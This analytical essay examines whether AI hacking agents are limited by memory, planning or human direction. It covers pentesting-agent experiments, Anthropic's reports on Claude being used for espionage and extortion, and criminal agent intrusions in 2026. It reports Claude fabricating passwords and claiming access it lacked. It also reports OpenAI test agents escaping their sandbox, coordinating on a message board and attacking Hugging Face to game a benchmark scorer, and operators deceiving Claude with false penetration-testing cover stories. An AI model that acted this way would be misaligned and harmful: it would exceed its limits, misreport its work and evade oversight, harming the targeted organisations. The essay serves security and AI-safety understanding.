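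Graphs also store relationships, such as which flaw enables which step and which step yields which password. They are still unusual. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, lists some form of long-term memory for 57% of the systems it compares, but a knowledge graph for only 10%.

*Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) makes the boldest claim for graphs, arguing that AI agents' supposed inability to chain attacks together is really a limit of the context window. In a demonstration, one database query returned an eight-step route to full control of a simulated corporate network. Giving the model that route instead of all the raw material cut the text it had to read by about 98%. But the facts were already in the graph, so the demonstration mainly shows that a database can find a path through data it contains. The study does not address the harder question of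 whether a model can fill the graph correctly from messy command output.

### The PentestGPT memory experiment

In September 2026, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested whether an extra record would help by comparing two generations of PentestGPT (*Big Enough to Break Out*, 2026). The older one ran Kimi K2.5, an open model, on the university's computers. A person typed each command and returned the output, but made no decisions. The scaffold trimmed the conversation to about forty messages, so early findings could drop out.

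The newer generation used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran its own commands. It divided the work between a Supervisor, which picked the next task, and an Executor, which performed it. Every call to either one started a fresh session with Claude's built-in memory switched off, so continuity depended entirely on a database outside the model.

The targets were three practice machines with deliberate flaws. Metasploitable 2 can be broken into in many independent ways. The other two, Bob and Tr0ll, each require a chain of actions, which the researchers divided into 14 subtasks. They gave credit for a subtask only if the transcript contained direct evidence that the agent had completed it.

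Without any added memory, Kimi K2.5 solved Metasploitable 2 in all five trials but never finished the other two machines, completing 7 subtasks in its single trial on Bob, and 9 and 7 in its two trials on Tr0ll. Opus 4.8 solved each machine in all three of its trials. We can't say how much of this difference is due to the model, because the scaffold, the memory and the degree of autonomy also changed. All three machines have public walkthroughs, which either model may have seen in training. Still, the Opus 4.8 runs show that an agent can complete a 14-subtask attack even if its model starts from a blank context at every decision.

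The newer PentestGPT illustrates the difference between a storage limit and a retrieval limit. A record reaches its storage limit when it has no room for another finding, which rarely happens because an ordinary disk can hold far more than an agent will write. It reaches a retrieval limit when a stored finding doesn't get back to the model at the time it is needed. PentestGPT's database keeps the full history, but the Supervisor receives only the open tasks, four recently closed ones, six recent observations, anything the current work formally depends on, and some short histories and totals. An older observation can therefore be missing from what the Supervisor receives while still being in the database.

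Lovelace and colleagues added a memory layer. In the newer system, code copied each observation into a set of notes, which the Supervisor could consult before ordering more exploration. In the older system, the model added its findings and dead ends to a small wiki after each cycle, and the scaffold put the wiki's summary at the start of the next input. Both sets of notes started empty in every trial.

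The averages for Opus 4.8 were as follows. It solved the machine in every trial, with or without the notes.

| Target | Decisions without notes | Decisions with notes | Cost without notes | Cost with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | $0.82 | $0.79 |
| Bob | 9.3 | 9.0 | $5.99 | $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | 9.0 | 6.3 | $3.60 | $3.04 |

The apparently substantial saving on Tr0ll rests on averages of only three trials each, and single runs can vary widely in cost. On Bob, runs without notes cost between $1.84 and $10.28. The researchers don't attribute the saving to the notes, because the notes had no repeated work to prevent. Even without them, Opus 4.8 never repeated an exploration task on any machine.

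The wiki didn't help Kimi K2.5 either. The model needed 2.4 cycles on average with or without it, but its reasoning time per cycle rose from 99 to 287 seconds because it had to keep the wiki up to date. In an early version of the newer system, the Executor could read the notes too. In one run, it spent so many turns looking things up that it ended one step short of full control.

Memory improved neither system, but the experiment left no room for success rates to rise. Opus 4.8 already succeeded every time, so memory could not have raised its rate. Kimi K2.5 received the wiki only on Metasploitable 2, which it also solved every time, and never on the two machines where it got stuck. The experiment is good evidence that extra memory adds overhead and doesn't help on short attacks, but it didn't test whether memory would help an agent that is failing.

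### Whether planning is the bottleneck

Lovelace and colleagues think that poor planning held the agents back more than poor memory did, because the transcripts of the three trials in which Kimi K2.5 got stuck contained useful facts that the model didn't act on. On the machine Bob, the model could already run commands, but it spent about six cycles on variations of one way to gain more rights and missed the passwords that would have given it full control. In one trial on Tr0ll, it found a file whose name was the password, tried the file's contents instead, and then guessed passwords for about ten cycles.

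The other Tr0ll trial fits this explanation less well. Kimi K2.5 spent about two-thirds of the run reanalysing material as if it were new. The researchers attributed the final failure to a later mistake, when the model misread a web path as a memory address. That may be right, but a wiki could have saved much of the earlier effort.

Three exploratory runs used Claude Opus 5 on a longer target, HackTheBox Enigma, with the added notes switched off. Each run used up its 60 decisions without breaking in. Nearly all of the 56 to 59 tasks in each run were exploration or testing, and the final records of two runs contain no attempt at an exploit. The Supervisor never ordered the same task twice, but it kept dividing its work on the same two services into smaller and smaller questions.

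This looks like poor planning, but a retrieval limit could produce some of the same behaviour. A Supervisor that sees only a handful of observations at a time may never see two related findings together, and would then have no good reason to commit to an attack. The absence of repeated tasks shows that it kept track of what it had done, but not that it had the right facts when it chose the next step. Rerunning Enigma with the notes switched on would help distinguish the two explanations, and the researchers name this as their next experiment.

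### Gains from structured state

Another paper from September 2026 reports large gains from a better record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attack Path*, built Intentest, an agent that keeps its progress in a graph of facts and intentions. A fact is something that an action has verified, and nobody can change it afterwards. An intention is a proposed next step, and it must start from facts already in the graph. If the step works, it adds new facts. Several agents can work in parallel and communicate only through the graph. (OpenAI's agents shared a record of a looser kind, a message board, during the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026.)

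The test used web challenges from real hacking competitions. Every system ran the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, for at most 40 rounds per challenge. VulnBot, the strongest of the five rivals overall, shares its findings as plain text.

| Difficulty | Intentest | VulnBot | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| Medium | 90.9% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| Hard | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
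| Overall | 88.2% | 44.1% | 41.2% |

The percentages imply that there were 34 challenges, of which Intentest solved 30 and VulnBot 15. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. Both used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it, which means that fixed weights alone do not set the limit on what an agent can do.

It is less clear that the graph was responsible. Intentest also has its own scheduler and a module that suggests tactics from past attack reports. Switching off the suggestions left the success rate unchanged, although solved challenges then took an average of 11 rounds instead of 7. Leaked solutions in those reports therefore probably don't explain the high score. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues couldn't remove the graph without rebuilding the system, so they never tested Intentest without it. They rely on the comparison with VulnBot, which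 differs from Intentest in other ways too.

On long tasks, VulnBot sometimes confused its own machine with the target and searched for the answer in the wrong place, which is a failure to keep track of state. It also overlooked an answer in the middle of a long output, and sometimes declared success when it had only worked out how an attack might go. A better record would help with the first failure, but it might not prevent the others.

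The challenges were also fairly short. Intentest needed an average of 9.4 rounds for the hard ones it solved. A round can produce a lot of output, but nine rounds give the agent little time to forget. I suspect the graph helps mainly by making the agent justify each step with something it has established, which is closer to planning than to memory. If so, the results from Tianjin and Virginia are compatible, because the Virginia notes changed what the Supervisor could look up, while Intentest's graph changes how the agent chooses what to do.

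Deng and colleagues tested memory more directly by adding the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time, using GPT-5.2. The memory system, which they added last, raised the score from 77% to 85% on 104 web challenges, from 11 to 12 of 13 practice machines, and from three to four of the five machines in the simulated Windows network. The gain on the web challenges is more convincing than the gains of a single machine, which are small, and results on the 13 practice machines varied by about one machine from trial to trial.

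The agents' different starting points explain the apparent conflict with the Virginia result. The basic agent in this test relied on a sliding window that drops old material, whereas the newer PentestGPT already had a complete database before anyone added notes to it. Adding a record helps an agent that lacks a reliable one, but makes little difference on short tasks if the agent already has one.

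### False entries in the record

A record can preserve mistakes as well as facts. While the original output is still in context, the model can reread it and find an error. Once a summary replaces the output, only the conclusion remains, and later sessions contain little that would cast doubt on it.

An agent that tries a stolen password while a file server is restarting may wrongly record that the password doesn't work. Every later session will then skip what may be the only route to the data. Wrongly recording that the agent controls a machine is just as harmful, because the agent will plan further steps from that machine and record those plans too. If each entry has an independent 5% chance of being false, a route that depends on ten entries has only about a 60% chance that all ten are true.

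Developers try to prevent this by requiring evidence. The newer PentestGPT accepts an observation only if ordinary code confirms that it is an exact passage from real command output, so the model can't record a password it made up. Dos Santos links each finding to a saved copy of the output, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. Each finding is also marked as confirmed, needing review or rejected, which keeps unproven claims out of the search for routes.

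These rules guarantee that the output existed, but the model may still misread it, as it did with the file server's genuine error message. Saving the output helps mainly because a later session can reread it and see that the server had refused the connection, not the password.

Evidence also does little to protect against a defender who plants false information. Deng and colleagues warn that a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract intruders, can fill an agent's record with convincing falsehoods. The decoy produces real output, so it passes the check. Other entries are true when the agent writes them but false a week later because someone has changed a password or replaced a machine.

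### How long records have kept an operation going

Most tests with published details of their record-keeping were short. Opus 4.8 averaged less than half an hour on Bob and Tr0ll, and PentestGPT v2's median run on the simulated Windows network took about three hours. The Enigma runs lasted longer than one of the provider's usage windows, so the researchers restarted them from the database, in one case after the target had crashed. It is therefore technically possible to resume an interrupted operation from a record, although none of these runs succeeded.

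The longest successful test was on AISI's Zero Energy range, where GPT-6 Astra typically worked for nearly two days and must have carried its findings forward in some compressed form. Many espionage operations last much longer than that.

Evidence about operations lasting several weeks comes from real attacks and is hard to interpret. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator who compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The recovered files contain 1,088 prompts from the operator and 5,317 commands that AI carried out, spread over 34 sessions. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and* instead reports a small group and a duration of two and a half months.

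On either account, the campaign lasted weeks and spanned many sessions. But the operator wrote a prompt for roughly every five commands, and could easily have reminded the agent where things stood. The figures also cover nine agencies, so we can't tell from them how long the agent worked inside any one network. This is good evidence that a person with an agent can keep a campaign going for weeks, but weak evidence that an agent could do so using only its own records.

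Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a stolen AI key for about three weeks. In that time they attacked several organisations and worked on their own online shop for stolen card data, so the three weeks are the length of their access to the model, not of a single intrusion.

Deng and colleagues doubted in early 2026 that agents could manage campaigns lasting several weeks. Their memory system preserves facts within a session, but they say it doesn't provide continuity between sessions, which human testers maintain by keeping a mental picture of the target and waiting for the right moment. They consider planning over weeks a separate problem from handling a long context. The runs on Zero Energy have since shown that agents can pursue a difficult goal for much longer than the tests available at the time suggested, but the doubt about campaigns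 of several weeks remains untested. A proper test would need a network that changes while the agent is away, so that the agent has to work out which of its notes are still true.

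## Human direction in the espionage campaign reported in November 2025

The third premise of the argument for a limit is that nothing outside the model supplies the learning it lacks. A human operator is the most obvious possible source of that learning, because a person can retain what the agent loses between sessions. Operators remember earlier targets, notice when a result looks wrong and improve with practice. If they pass on what they learn, the attack as a whole can improve while the model's weights stay fixed.

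Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four.

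Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the US of using the subject to smear China. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly confirmed the attribution.

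### The framework and the six phases

The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The scaffold split each attack into small tasks, gave them to separate copies of Claude and connected those copies to ordinary security tools, most of them open source. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the scaffold and that building it was the hardest part of the operation.

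Claude's training should have made it refuse, so the operators claimed to work for security firms carrying out defensive tests. They also split the work into tasks that each looked harmless, which left the individual copies of Claude without the context needed to plan the campaign. Some of the human direction may therefore have been necessary only because the operators had to hide their purpose from the model.

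Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel | Reviewed the results |
| 3. Finding and exploiting flaws | Searched for flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to active exploitation |
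| 4. Stealing passwords and lateral movement | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised their use on sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Wrote records of the whole attack | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

In one of the successful intrusions, Claude mapped the internal network and picked out valuable systems such as databases without human guidance. Agents have learned about targets in the same way in simulated networks, but this network was real. In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimates that each hacking campaign needed human decisions at perhaps four to six critical points.

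### The claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It doesn't explain how it arrived at these figures, which it applies to tactical work in the full report but to the whole campaign in the summary. The difference matters because people alone chose the 30 organisations to spy on, which is strategic work.

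The report gives times for two examples, which allow a rough check of the human share. If the operator spends $h$ minutes and Claude spends $a$ minutes, the human share by clock time is $h/(h+a)$.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8% to 14.3% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4% to 14.3% |

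The lowest figure for the human share combines the shortest review with the longest run, $2/(2+240)\approx 0.8\%$, and the highest combines the longest review with the shortest run, $10/(10+60)\approx 14.3\%$. If longer reviews went with longer runs, as seems likely, the share was about 3 to 5%.

By this measure, people did even less than Anthropic estimates. But Claude's hours presumably include time spent waiting for a scanner or another tool to finish, and the operator's minutes leave out building the framework. If building it took 300 hours, which is purely a guess, spreading those hours evenly over 30 targets would add ten hours of human work per target. The human share would then be between 50 and 78% for a target that went through both examples. It would fall again if the group reused the framework on thousands of targets, so the percentage depends heavily on what one counts.

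Anthropic also cites the speed of the attack as evidence of autonomy. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands per second" in its summary and corrected this the next day.) People can't type that fast, so they didn't enter the commands one by one. But ordinary scanning software is fast too, and speed doesn't show who made the important decisions.

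### Why effort does not measure judgement

Even an accurate estimate of how much of the work humans did would not show who made the decisive judgements. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress in December 2025. The hearing record, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes his preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. The manager would be one of eleven people, or 9% of the headcount. But that manager could add nothing by approving everything, or could determine whether the team succeeds by stopping it from pursuing a false lead.

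Suppose an attack has five decision points, and at each one there is a 20% chance that Claude makes an error that would ruin the attack if nobody caught it. Without any correction, the attack succeeds with probability $0.8^5\approx 33\%$. An operator who catches every error raises this to 100%. Another operator could spend the same few minutes on reviews, and so do the same share of the work, but catch no errors and leave the probability at 33%.

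Measuring the operator's contribution would require running the same attack with and without the operator. Researchers could do this on a cyber range, but Anthropic had only the records of a real campaign.

Klein's account in The Wall Street Journal suggests that the operators sometimes merely told Claude to continue or stop, and at other times questioned a result, with messages like "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" Telling Claude to continue may have been only a way of giving permission. A state has good reasons to control what its spies do in another government's network, however skilled the agent is. Questioning a result gives the model information it lacked, even if only that the operator doubts the result. XBOW found that routinely asking a model whether it is sure doesn't help much, but an operator who asks only when something looks wrong is also telling the model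 which result to check.

Graham listed the need for human approval among the campaign's "critical limitations". His examples were moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. The attackers may have required approval for all three by choice, so the examples are weak evidence that Claude would have failed without it. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which had invited him to testify, cautiously described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

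The operators kept office hours, which Klein cited as evidence of who they were. These hours also suggest that they supervised Claude more closely than a handful of decision points would require. An agent that needed no supervision could have worked through nights and weekends, but most of the activity took place during the working day, so an operator was probably nearby for much of it. The operators may still have been doing something else while Claude worked.

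### Several days of work and a handover

The framework's software tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from separate sessions. Claude also wrote structured files listing the services it had discovered, the passwords and data it had stolen, and the techniques it had used. According to Anthropic, these records allowed complex attacks to resume after interruptions over several days without an operator having to piece together what had happened. The files also made it easier for one operator to take over from another.

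This is good evidence that external records can work in a real operation, but the operation was short by the standards of espionage. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days, so it could have observed the attacks for at most about three and a half weeks. It claims continuity only over days.

Anthropic also has evidence suggesting that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it can't say how those teams worked or whether they used AI. The group may have doubted that its framework could operate inside a network for a long time, or it may have had separate teams for breaking in and for spying. We can learn very little from this case about how a frozen-weight agent would perform over months inside one target.

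### Invented passwords and exaggerated findings

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Anthropic reports that Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would claim access to an internal system it had not entered, and that this made human review necessary. Graham told Congress that checking these claims took time and made the operation less effective.

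These errors are the best evidence that the operators did more than give permission, but some of the checking didn't need a person. Ordinary code can test whether a password works, much as XBOW's validators test flaws. Checking whether a document is secret or valuable to a spy is harder, because that depends on what is already public and what the spy's employer wants to know. A better framework could therefore have checked the passwords, but people might still have had to judge the documents.

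Anthropic says the attackers had to validate all of Claude's claims carefully, but in its first example the operator spends at most ten minutes reviewing up to four hours of work. The operators may have read only summaries and missed some errors. Or they may have checked the results at other times, in which case the human share of the work was higher than the examples suggest.

### What outsiders doubted

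Many security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that help defenders recognise an attack. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But according to CyberScoop, she pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results had been. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's report with one from October 2025 by the security firm Volexity, which included indicators of compromise for a group that used language models and was believed to be linked to China.

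Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told Congress that the company had taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers. This answers much of the complaint that Anthropic had not helped defenders. But the indicators don't help outsiders check the claim about autonomy, because that would require records of what the operators and Claude wrote to each other. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists the techniques used in the campaign, but takes almost all of them from Anthropic's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

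Critics also objected that the attackers had relied on common tools. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that many researchers compared the advance to Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit. Graham agreed that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. The comparison is only partly fair, since Metasploit does not read a stolen database and decide what is valuable. But the campaign is a poor test of whether frozen weights prevent an agent from acquiring new skills, because it relied on known methods and, as far as we know, never required new skills.

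Anthropic's later analysis also attributes the campaign's novelty to how the group connected known techniques. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used. Guru and her colleagues attribute the score to how the framework chained the stages of an attack.

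Most of the other attackers asked AI for help with preparation, such as writing malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, where an intruder has to respond to an unfamiliar network. The rest may have done this themselves or with other software, or Anthropic may have banned them before they reached that stage.

Other critics doubted the autonomy claim itself. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in comments to Ars Technica why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with refusals and nonsense. But Anthropic claims that Claude did up to 90% of the work, not that it succeeded 90% of the time. Claude evidently did most of the work and still failed often.

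Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, makes a better objection. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, she describes the campaign as "a hybrid model" in which AI carried out the stages while people supervised the critical decisions. She doubts the 90% figure because complex stages are difficult to chain without human validation, and the errors Anthropic reported suggest that Claude's work needed correcting. In the same article, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, calls the attacks themselves trivial but worries that AI largely directed their sequence. He and Mitrokotsa seem to agree on most of what happened but to disagree about how much the supervision mattered.

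SC Media puts the campaign's low success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, and Ars Technica asks whether more traditional methods would have done better. We can't tell without knowing how often human teams break into comparable targets. Some of the unsuccessful attacks might also have succeeded with more time, since Anthropic banned the accounts while the campaign was under way.

### The extortion case of August 2025

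Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude helped break into networks, analysed the stolen files and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

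The operator supplied knowledge directly, by keeping preferred methods and target priorities in an instruction file that Claude Code used in every session. The file also contained a cover story about authorised security testing. It acted as a kind of external record, but the knowledge in it came from a person rather than from Claude's own findings. Claude could also respond to results within a session, and it suggested other approaches when its first attempts to avoid antivirus software failed.

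By November, Anthropic was presenting the case it had reported in August as less autonomous than GTG-1002's campaign. It wrote that people in the earlier case had remained "very much in the loop" and had directed the operations, whereas GTG-1002's operators intervened much less often despite the larger scale of their campaign. In August, Anthropic had emphasised how much Claude did, saying that it had made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how to enter networks and what data to take. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

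These descriptions are hard to reconcile. An agent can execute every stage while a person directs it, so the term "end-to-end" is little evidence of who made the decisions. The two cases probably do differ, since GTG-1002 had a framework that moved attacks from one phase to the next, while the extortionist seems to have worked with Claude more interactively. But Anthropic doesn't report what share of the work Claude did in the August case, so we can't quantify the difference.

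### What the operators learned

In both cases, people supplied knowledge the model lacked or corrected it. The third premise therefore fails for attackers who have skilled people available, although neither case shows how much of this help was necessary. Later intrusions by more automated frameworks are a better test of that.

After a few weeks of reviewing Claude's work, an operator would have learned which claims to distrust, which kinds of target were worth another attempt and how to word a task to get a useful answer. Anthropic doesn't say whether GTG-1002's operators revised their framework, but they could have done so between any two attacks. For example, if they had noticed that Claude often claimed access it did not have, they could have added a step to test those claims.

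Claude could not learn this lesson in the same way. Its weights did not change between targets, so inventing a password for one organisation did not in itself make it more careful with another. The files it wrote carried some of its experience forward and helped the framework plan the next stage, but they mainly recorded what Claude had found and done. A warning about Claude's own habits would have helped a later session only if someone had noticed the pattern and written it down, and the people checking its work were best placed to do that.

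## Intrusions in 2026 with little or no human direction

GTG-1002's operators chose the targets, approved the main steps and caught some of Claude's mistakes. An agent that depends on such judgement should go wrong without it, especially in an unfamiliar network. Several intrusions in 2026 tested this. In some, criminals or spies handed whole stages of an attack to software. In others, agents being evaluated by AI developers and a government institute attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to target. The attacks by criminals and spies are closer to what defenders fear, but investigators usually recovered only partial records of them. The evaluations left much better records, but the agents were working under unusual conditions.

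### From a patch to an attack

In November 2026 Google reported that attackers had automated both the search for flaws and their exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time", as quoted by Help Net Security. The evidence came from exploit_agent, which Google found on a server the operator had left exposed. Its agents use both commercial and locally run models. They develop exploits from patches for popular web applications, then run those exploits.

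The server also held data stolen from victims, so its operator had almost certainly broken into real systems. It is less certain whether exploit_agent had done so by itself, because some or all of the data could have come from ordinary scripts stored next to it, which guessed passwords and planted webshells (hidden programs that let an intruder return). A comment in a configuration file called the project a "pilot". This evidence does not show how many of the exploits worked.

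A person seems to have chosen the kind of victim, since the stolen data suggests an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. The agents then needed little knowledge of any one site, because an exploit for a popular application should work on many sites that haven't patched it. Kumari, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, adds that the server had scripts for exploring a network after entry. But nothing on the server showed an agent working out an unfamiliar network, which is much harder than running a prepared script.

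According to CyberInsider, Google had said in an earlier report, for the third quarter, that it had not seen attackers run fully autonomous systems that find zero-days and use them on real targets. The discovery of exploit_agent does not contradict this, because exploit_agent starts from flaws that the software's makers have already fixed.

### Frameworks that anyone can download

Other attackers use agent frameworks that developers published for authorised security tests. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX. Attackers have used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology and other sectors, according to the FBI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once.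 If so, these operators contribute far less than GTG-1002's did, because they lack the skill to correct the agent, though they presumably still choose whom to attack. The statement gives no success rate, so we can't tell whether ARTEX gets into well-run networks or only neglected ones.

Google's description of ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI and similar tools suggests that they work against neglected systems. Google says the tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics according to the target's responses. CAIRN's agents repeatedly observe, assess, decide and act, much like the agents in laboratory tests. From late August to early October, one attacker used a customised version of PentAGI against organisations in Asia for reconnaissance and vulnerability scanning, which are only the steps before a break-in.

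Kumari reports that in an August campaign against PaperCut, a product for managing printers, attackers used AI to help build exploits, identify targets and attack hundreds of organisations. One attacker went from a first foothold to administrator rights over a victim's Windows domain within minutes. That leaves little time for an operator to think, but a prepared script can be just as fast. It is not known how much of the work in this campaign humans did.

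### Criminal agents left to run

In the second quarter of 2026, a suspected financially motivated attacker built and launched a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled the operation there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instruction files. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, collected credentials and fixed errors without continuous human input. They compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

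The instruction files served as playbooks, so the attacker had supplied some judgement in advance, as the extortionist of August 2025 had. The agents probably attacked whoever turned out to be exposed. Each system was new to them, but they could look for the same few mistakes everywhere and move on when they found none. Google also found a server running a reconnaissance platform named Recon, with files for knowledge and memory and a store of more than 23,800 stolen secrets, so criminals are evidently also giving their agents external records.

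The criminal case closest to a full intrusion by an agent is JADEPUFFER, a ransomware attack in late June. According to Fidelis Security, the security company Sysdig concluded that a single agent explored the network, stole credentials, moved to other machines and destroyed data. No operator issued commands between the initial access and the extortion. When one login failed, the agent found a working fix in 31 seconds. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* says the agent didn't accomplish every step, possibly because a person prepared the attack or gained the first access.

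It is unclear who picked the victim, and investigators who see an attack mainly from the victim's side can't easily rule out that an operator occasionally gave the agent hints. If Sysdig is right, though, the agent navigated an unfamiliar network and corrected its own mistakes using only what was in its context and records.

Agents working without supervision also make mistakes that a person might have caught. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker whose agent used a DeepSeek model to list vulnerabilities, download public exploits and try them on targets. The agent started a file server in its home directory, which exposed the attacker's tools, configuration and session logs to the researchers.

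Symantec's researchers captured the instructions for another agent in summer 2026, using a honeypot that imitates an unprotected AI service. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent had about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, from scanning for targets to stealing credentials. None of its techniques were new, and because the honeypot never executed the tools, the capture shows what the agent's makers intended but not whether it would have succeeded.

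This agent runs on AI services that it hijacks from other people, so its model may change from day to day. Its makers therefore can't rely on a model's weights to retain lessons from earlier victims, and would have to store those lessons in the instructions or an external record. There is no sign that any of the other criminal tools updated a model's weights during an attack either.

Exploit_agent, Recon and the agent that Unit 42 studied all came to light because of an exposed server. Careful attackers are probably underrepresented among the known cases, and their tools may be better. This may partly explain Google's remark that current frameworks give up stealth for speed, since investigators are less likely to find stealthy ones.

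### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed record of an intrusion without a human operator comes from OpenAI. On 7 July 2026 it began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, but some got out of the test environment through flaws in a service inside it.

OpenAI later let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6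 Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process users' datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They got from the first worker to high-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. The security company Elastic reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and it describes the attack path as familiar.

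Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target or asked for an attack on it. The agents were also, as far as anyone has reported, unfamiliar with its internal network, and they had to find exploitable flaws in it. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* (McKerchar), a Sophos executive grants that this was an end-to-end intrusion by AI, but he says its techniques were not novel and considers the incident more about containment than about attackers. That is a sensible lesson for OpenAI, but the lack of intent matters little for judging what a frozen-weight agent can do, because someone could direct the same abilities at a target on purpose.

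### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the benchmark by accessing its solutions (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but think the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Their interpretation is probably better because they had the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have.

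It also fits the agents' situation better. Many believed that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no solution to steal, and they were probably often right. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that count as proof of success. They held back because the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. They therefore spent days trying to get around this check, and attacked another company to do so, but OpenAI's version did not include it.

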